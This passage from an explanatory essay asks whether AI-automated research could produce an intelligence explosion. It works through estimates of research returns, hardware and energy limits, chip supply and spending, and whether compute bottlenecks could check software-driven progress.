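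*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates two causes of diminishing returns. In the "fishing out" effect, the same rate of progress takes more research as people make the easier discoveries. In the "stepping on toes" effect, adding researchers who work at the same time tends to bring less and less extra progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes from rising spending and shrinking gains that AI is not heading for an intelligence explosion. It argues that if the intelligence-explosion hypothesis were true, each improvement should take less effort than the last. By its figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion at the start of the decade to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

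The choice of test is a problem because a percentage score can't go above 100, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. The more important mistake is overlooking that an intelligence explosion can continue even if each improvement takes far more effort than the last, provided that the machines supply the extra effort quickly enough.

### The threshold

A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows how quickly that is:

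dA/dt = L^m × A^(1 − b)

*A* is the quality of AI software, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *m* allows for stepping on toes. If *m* is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent *b* allows for fishing out, and a higher *b* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^m/A^b

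With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. Now suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour the chips supply. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and in suitable units

growth rate = A^(m − b)

Growth speeds up if *m* is greater than *b*, that is, if *r* = *m*/*b* is greater than 1. It is exponential if *r* equals 1 and slows if *r* is less than 1. This is the growth equation from the previous section with *a* equal to *m* − *b*.

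When research effort grows steadily, the ratio *r* is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data, before machines do all the research.

In the table, the first doubling of *A* takes one year in every row, and *m* is 0.6.

| Who does the research | b | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for *A* to grow 1,024-fold |
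|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.68 times | 264 years |
| Machines | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 16.7 years |
| Machines | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years |

When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress does not keep accelerating on its own. Even so, the machines achieve in under 17 years what the fixed human workforce would need 264 years to do. A value of *r* below 1 means only that progress slows down after the machines take over, and it may be very fast when they do.

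The last row is an explosion, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Each doubling of *A* takes 87% more research labour than the one before. By the time *A* has grown 1,024-fold, there are 1,024 times as many machine researchers, but the growth rate has only doubled. Research productivity, as Bloom and his colleagues measured it, would have fallen by a factor of 512. Rising research effort is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion unless we also know how fast the technology improved.

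The number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over about four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so *r* is nearly 5. For the whole economy, if income per person grows at 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years while effort doubles every 13, so *r* is about 0.4. The same study therefore has one case far above the threshold and another well below it.

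A denser chip does not do any research by itself, so an *r* of 5 doesn't mean chips could have improved themselves explosively. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom and his colleagues measured research by its total cost, which includes equipment. An *r* for labour alone, with equipment held fixed, would be lower.

### What is *r* for AI software?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that *r* could well be above 1 once machines have fully automated AI research.

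Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's did, software quality has tripled. They measured effort by counting research papers in each field, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors.

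The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if these estimates still held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three fields, *m* is 1.40 and *b* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

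This result depends on more than *r*, an estimate of which can show whether progress will accelerate but leaves considerable doubt about how fast. An *m* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, as if extra researchers made everyone else more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months instead of 17.

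The measure of effort is also weak. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision researchers whose work contributed much to "residual connections", a technique that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on staff and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of the effort and labour for one-third, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96. But they leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would reduce the growth in effort and raise *r*.

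For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for training. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when there is plenty of training compute but fairly small ones when there is little. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore come from more hardware, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues note an error in the other direction, since most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools.

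Even a correct estimate for the past might not apply after automation. Economists have tested the equation on inputs and technologies that grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply research labour many times in a few years. With enough researchers, the equation predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited supply of people as good as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish. If research compute is also scarce, their simplest correction cuts every estimate to a third, leaving them all below 1.

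Like the economists' models that Ord criticised, the equation treats better software as more researchers. If software becomes cleverer rather than cheaper to run, somebody has to decide how many ordinary researchers one cleverer researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably make little difference to the world. Tadepalli similarly finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

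He therefore replaces *r* with two measures. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of machine labour doubles when research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by tasks only humans can do doubles when research effort doubles. Both must be above 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that machines can't do slow the research. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, with less machine labour for each.

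To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the longest tasks that AI systems succeed at half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. This length has doubled every four to seven months. He combines the trend with an assumption about how many research tasks are longer still, and takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
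|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates are above the threshold, but the one for efficiency is only barely above it. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. His model excludes the compute needed for training and experiments, so that percentage is not a full forecast. He also assumes that each improvement in AI technology produces the same proportional gains in efficiency and capability at every level, which is close to what Chalmers assumed in 2010.

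Tadepalli's most useful result is that efficiency progress is the input to measure next. It accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

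## Can computing hardware keep getting faster and cheaper?

The estimates of *r* assume a fixed stock of chips. The older arguments relied on chips improving, though their authors measured improvement differently. Solomonoff followed the cost of computing, Yudkowsky its speed, and Vinge the general trend of hardware progress. For several decades the choice of measure made little difference, because smaller transistors were faster and cheaper and used less power. In the mid-2000s, speed, cost and power use began to improve at different rates.

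| Trend | What it measures | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (Moore's law) | How many transistors fit on a given area of chip | Doubled about every two years for decades |
| Clock speed | How many steps a processor takes each second | Almost flat since about 2006 |
| Computation per dollar | How much computing power a dollar's worth of chips provides | Doubled every 1.7 years for AI chips, 2023 to 2025 |
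| Total computation bought | The combined power of all the chips sold in a period | Has doubled every nine months for AI chips since 2024 |

The last two rows use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and electricity used for AI. The total has grown fastest because buyers have been spending more as well as getting more for each dollar.

Each trend matters to a different version of the argument. To do the same reasoning in less time, a machine must perform each step faster or do more steps at once. A company that wants to run millions of machine researchers needs a lot of total computing power, which it can get by buying more chips even if the chips don't improve.

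### Why clock speeds stalled

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks in proportion. If its length shrinks by 30%, twice as many transistors fit on the chip, they run 40% faster, and the chip uses the same power as before (*Multicore Challenges*).

The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Shrinking the transistor multiplies *C* by 0.7 and *f* by 1.4, and Dennard's rule also multiplies *V* by 0.7. The product is about 0.5. Each transistor uses half as much power, there are twice as many of them, and the heat from the chip doesn't change.

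The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch and small transistors leak current even when off. A transistor's switching power depends on its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its frequency. If the voltage stays the same, these change by a factor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or roughly 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. *Dennard scaling* dates the first signs of trouble to a version of Intel's Pentium 4 processor in 2004, and the breakdown to around 2006.

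Engineers could keep adding transistors or raising the clock speed, but doing both would overheat the chip. They chose to add transistors, and clock speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz, or four billion cycles a second.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) warned that the power problem might soon limit the number of cores as well. AI developers partly escaped this limit because neural networks mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers, which a chip can do with many simple units working in parallel.

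Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, shows the results. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives its clock speed as 1.83 gigahertz, less than half that of the fastest processors of 2006. But the chip can do about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 540,000 per clock cycle.

Good was therefore right in 1965 to expect an "ultraparallel" machine. Vinge's warning sign is harder to score. One hardware curve did level off in the mid-2000s, slightly later than in his scenario of a future without a Singularity, but the cause was heat, and he had expected it to be design work that nobody could automate. Total performance also kept rising. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, the speed of 16-bit calculation doubled every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There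 Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

Parallel chips can't shorten a calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before, and this is a serious weakness for the argument. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory. The speed at which a single copy can run therefore depends heavily on how fast memory can supply data, which has improved much more slowly than calculation speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory attached to each chip and the speed of access to it both doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, calculation becomes about 130 times as fast over ten years, and memory access about eight times as fast.

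A chip can fetch a model's weights from memory once and use them for many copies of the model running together. Recent hardware progress has therefore increased the number of machine researchers we could run more than the speed of each one. We can't infer from a graph of total computing power that a machine will think a million times faster than its masters, as the imprisoned mind Vinge imagined does.

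Designers are working on the memory problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index measures the chips' combined capacity, so it doesn't show how much faster a single agent has become.

### How close are the physical limits?

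In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit calculation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Engineers could never close this gap completely with ordinary circuits, because each calculation involves many bits and a transistor that switched with the minimum energy would make far too many errors.

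Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the gap engineers could close in CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present chips. They added the energy used to switch transistors, which is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches in a calculation, to the energy used to charge the wires between them. The wire energy depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Wire energy has been hard to reduce because the capacitance of a centimetre of wire on a chip hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

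Several of the inputs are very uncertain. For example, a simple calculation on 4-bit numbers might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 switches. Ho and colleagues therefore drew random values from the range for each input, and found an even chance that efficiency would stop improving before it reached about 207 times that of the H100. One standard deviation either way is a factor of about five, giving a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

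A 200-fold gain is less than eight doublings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year, and at that rate chips would reach the full gain in about 16 years.

A 200-fold ceiling on energy efficiency rules out unlimited progress in CMOS but still allows an enormous gain. A company that could run a million machine researchers today could run 200 million on the same electricity supply. The ceiling also wouldn't have much effect on the timing of even the most extreme forecast. In Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings, computers are 128 times as fast as at the start when the seventh doubling ends, eleven days before their speed would become infinite. A 200-fold ceiling would therefore take effect only in those last eleven days.

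The ceiling applies to computing per joule, so more power stations would still allow more computing. It also applies to only one technology. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing because it is very hard to build into digital chips, though in principle it avoids erasing bits and so escapes Landauer's minimum. They also left out chips that compute with light.

Engineering limits may hold chips back well before physical limits do. In an industry forecast cited by Ho and colleagues, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, about 1.6 times as many would fit on the same area. Fifteen years of Moore's law at its old pace would have multiplied the number by about 180. Ho and colleagues consider the forecast pessimistic, since more basic arguments suggest that much smaller transistors are possible.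 Manufacturers can also stack circuits in layers, although heat is harder to remove from a stack.

The speed of light also limits how fast computers can run. Light travels about 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100's clock. If the clock ran a hundred times faster, light would travel only 1.6 millimetres per cycle, while the chip is nearly three centimetres across. A signal crossing a 500-metre data centre takes about 3,000 of the H100's current cycles. Distance therefore limits how fast one large mind could think much more than it limits how many separate minds a company could run.

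### How much of the growth comes from spending?

A company can double its computing power by buying twice as many chips or by waiting for chips that are twice as fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of growth, using data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The computing power of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

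Chips also became more expensive, so the number of chips understates how much of the growth came from higher spending. The hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year while their performance rose 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures for 24 types of AI chip allow the same calculation for the whole market. The table multiplies each chip's performance per dollar by the amount spent on it, in constant 2025 dollars.

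| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1 times | slightly down | 4.0 times |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Whole period | 15.9 times | 2.5 times | 40 times |

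Quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The computing power sold doubled about 5.3 times, and four of those doublings, or three-quarters of the growth, came from higher spending.

By the last year, however, better chips were contributing slightly more than extra money. Buyers were switching to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Performance per dollar tends to jump when a new generation arrives and stay nearly flat in between, so one such year is weak evidence of a lasting change. The performance figures are also theoretical peaks, which chips do not reach when memory supplies data too slowly.

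Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If performance per dollar keeps improving at its average of 49% a year, spending has to rise by 68% a year for the amount of computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold annually. With flat spending, that amount would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

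Capital spending on AI can't keep growing by 68% a year for long. Epoch AI describes it as approaching $1 trillion a year, and after five more years at that rate it would exceed $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was already on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

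How far the growth supports the argument for an intelligence explosion depends partly on where the money comes from. If AI systems earn the revenue that pays for the next chips, spending is part of the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If investors are paying in the hope of future profits, the money comes from outside the loop and can stop when they lose confidence. Pilz and colleagues think the growth can continue only if AI applications produce enough economic value. Figures for total spending don't show how much comes from each source.

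### Factories, memory and electricity

However much buyers spend, the supply of chips is limited by what factories can make. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Production of AI chips could grow faster than total factory capacity for a while, because manufacturers could switch capacity from chips for phones and other products. They can do this only until AI chips take up most of the capacity.

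Estimates of the future supply of AI chips differ greatly. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that output would grow between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year until 2030, and derive a range of 7.4 million to 144 million chips for that year. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s might be available for training by 2030. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the AI chips sold by January 2026 were equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s.

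Some improvements in individual chips also use more factory capacity. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon limits the size of a single piece, and Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached that limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor with Blackwell in 2024. A processor made of two full-sized pieces can do twice the work of one but needs twice the silicon, so the total computing power a factory can produce stays the same.

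Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. If a manufacturer can make 30% more processors but only 10% more of this memory, it can sell only 10% more finished chips with the usual amount of memory. It could put less memory in each chip, but the processors would then spend more time waiting for data.

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint. The power needs of the leading machines had doubled every year, because computing power grew 2.5-fold each year while efficiency improved only 1.34-fold. In March 2025 the largest machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. If the same trends continued, the largest machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Epoch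 AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

So far, builders have kept ahead of the trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that a machine in June 2026 would be equivalent to 500,000 H100s and need 600 megawatts. Epoch AI has since listed a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months.

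This shows that one or two gigawatts were obtainable, but it is weak evidence that nine would be. All the AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York State. Doubling that takes many power stations, turbines and grid connections, and AI companies compete for them with everybody else. Companies can avoid the limits of any one site by spreading a training run over several, but this doesn't reduce the total electricity they need.

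### A slowdown after 2027?

Other sources of growth are also running out. Since 2018, about a third of the growth in the computation used to train leading models has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. The leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it, which cannot exceed 100%.

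Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, argues that each tenfold increase in computation tends to take longer than the one before. Larger projects take longer to get from plan to finished product, and investors asked for hundreds of billions of dollars are likely to wait for returns from one stage before they pay for the next. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts a more drastic slowdown, with training computation growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029.

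Ord also expects a slowdown, but in AI progress rather than chip supply. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argued that companies could increase reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, very quickly while it was a small part of the total cost. Ord thought the computation used for it could grow roughly tenfold before matching that used in a model's initial training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Any further increase would require a larger total budget.

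He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. He estimates that matching the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions both parts of the argument. Ord took the 10,000-fold figure from the slopes of a few published graphs whose horizontal axes OpenAI had left unnumbered, and better training methods may have improved the returns since. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and in December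 a newer model needed about five million. Because the newer model's price per token was higher, the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months.

At the faster end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a machine can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warns that benchmark results may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but are less reliable elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers further evidence against Ord. It found that AI systems had not become more expensive relative to people as they took on longer tasks. It also found that the length of task they could manage still doubled about every three months when it capped their spending at 1/32 of the human cost.

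The reply weakens Ord's claim that the costs will persist, but it does less to counter his prediction, because a company can make last year's abilities ten times cheaper and still find the next advance slow and expensive. The price of old abilities still matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. Once a system can do a researcher's job, a fivefold annual fall in cost would let a company run five times as many each year on the same budget. Redwood Research's result bears more directly on progress at the frontier, since it concerns how quickly new abilities appear. None of this evidence comes from 2027 or later, so Ord's forecast remains untested.

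### Could AI speed up the hardware?

AI could help most with design. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in Nvidia's chips to changes in what they contain. In 2017, for example, Nvidia added units called tensor cores, which in their first version did 64 multiplications and additions per cycle. Smaller transistors helped, but engineers also had to find a better way to use them.

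There is probably room for more improvement of this kind. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit calculation it can do in a cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplying circuit needs. The extra transistors control the calculations and let the chip run different kinds of program. A machine designer might remove some of this overhead, but the chip would be less flexible and could become useless if AI methods changed.

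Other design gains can't be repeated many times. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and now sometimes 4-bit ones, which need much simpler circuits, but two more halvings would leave a single bit.

A faster designer still has to wait for manufacture. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design, six to make and test, and six to install in data centres. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the total falls from 36 months to 13. Cutting the design work further, to one minute, saves only about one more month. The silicon for an advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory, passing through hundreds of steps. Near the end of Solomonoff's forecast, the cost of computing halves every two weeks. New chips could not keep up with that pace unless somebody first found a very different way to make them.

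Faster chips also take time to raise the world's total computing power. If each year's production is half as large as the number of chips already in use, total computing power rises from 100 to 150 units in a year with no change in design. If the new chips are twice as fast, it rises to 200. So doubling the speed of new chips gives the world only a third more computing power at the end of the year than it would otherwise have had.

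AI could also help existing factories produce more working chips, for example by finding the causes of defects. If AI helped to raise the share of a factory's chips that work from 60% to 90%, output would rise by half without any new construction. A gain that large couldn't be repeated, since the share can't go above 100%. Improvements to the manufacturing process itself depend on experiments with real materials. Better simulations might reduce the number of failed experiments, but engineers would still have to make and test the chips.

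Construction is harder to speed up. AI can plan a factory or a power station and might help with permit applications, but it can't by itself pour concrete, build turbines or produce the machines that print circuits. Capable robots would speed up much of this work, but people would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them.

Until then, the shortage is likely to shift from researchers to equipment. Progress in chips requires ever more researchers. AI could do their work, but the research would then have to wait for the same factories, memory and electricity that AI companies are waiting for.

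## Can better software alone drive the explosion if compute is fixed?

Much of the recent debate is about software, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is tested, while new chips take years to arrive in large numbers. Chan and colleagues use "software" broadly to cover data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory runs its research.

The machine workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of machine researchers. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

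More efficient software would then enlarge this workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would make it 100 times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Their range is wide because the price of a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A hundredfold gain would take about two years at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware. Tadepalli uses an estimate of the gain from software alone, which is about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about four years.

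### Ideas need testing

AI researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new method will work. They usually have to train a model with it and measure the result, which takes compute.

Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and 500,000 chips for their experiments, or 100 chips each. Five million machine researchers then take over the work, and the number of chips stays the same. Each machine has a tenth of a chip for experiments. However quickly the machines write code and propose ideas, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested. The machines also need chips to run on, so a company that adds more of them may have to take chips away from experiments.

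An optimist could reply that good researchers would keep progress fast by choosing their experiments well. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's answer that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. On this view, once researchers are using a fixed stock of chips as well as possible, progress has to slow.

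The harder it is to replace experiments with thought, the stronger this objection is. A researcher with plenty of time can run smaller tests, stop failures early, or work out in advance which experiments aren't worth running. Economists have a standard way to describe how far this substitution can go.

### Complements and substitutes

Let *L* be the amount of research labour, human or machine, and *K* the compute available for experiments. A common formula for the research effort, *F*, that they produce together is

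F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight for simplicity. The important number is σ, the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily a company can use one input in place of the other. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about 20% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, the company can't replace either input with the other, just as a taxi firm can't put two cars on the road with one driver.

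Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

Now let labour rise from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1. If the inputs are complements and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

F = 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 1/0.505 = 1.98

If they are substitutes and σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and

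F = (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)² = 5.5² = 30.25

The same hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 2 in one case and 30 in the other. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ and larger workforces.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
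| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

The row for 0.71 is close to an estimate for American manufacturing. According to Forethought, Epoch AI cited that estimate to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Other estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling on research effort between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

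Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with the standard equation for research, in which *r* must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They found that the condition depends on σ:

- If labour and compute are substitutes, *r* still has to exceed only 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. With a weight of one-third, the threshold is 3. This is the correction that pushed all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold.
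- If labour and compute are complements, effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible. If it were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from machines.

These conditions are for acceleration that never stops, and a large but temporary acceleration requires much less. If σ is 0.83 and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, 10,000 times the labour would produce fifteen years of progress at today's pace in the first year. Progress would then slow as research became more difficult.

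### The record of four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and Whitfill and Wu measured how the companies changed their compute per employee in response.

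When they measured compute as the number of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

They then considered that a researcher may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. An experiment that was full-sized in 2016 would have been tiny by 2024. So they replaced the number of calculations with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, estimated from its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

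The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on people. Spending a larger share on calculations as they got cheaper suggests that the companies were using them in place of researchers, so calculations look like a substitute. But models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a larger share on them, probably because they couldn't do without them, so near-frontier experiments look like a complement to researchers.

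Better software helps with the shortage in only one of these versions. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments that reach a given level of ability. But the same algorithm also makes the company's largest model more capable, so near-frontier experiments have to reach a higher level, and the company can run only as many of them as before.

There is a good argument against each version. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of the largest models to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if only the number of calculations mattered. The near-frontier version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu's only evidence of how a company divided its compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This version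 therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of its two inputs.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results. With DeepMind alone, for which they had the best wage data, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate dropped to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. They describe this result as qualitatively similar. The margin of error includes 1, and with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 would be more than 300-fold. By their own condition, however, an elasticity of 0.89 makes an endless explosion implausible.

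The more serious problem is that a software intelligence explosion would reverse the recent trend. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned to use more and more compute per researcher. In a software intelligence explosion, they would have to use vastly more researchers per unit of compute. Under the formula, the two changes are equally easy, but nobody has tested that in AI research.

### How large do experiments have to be?

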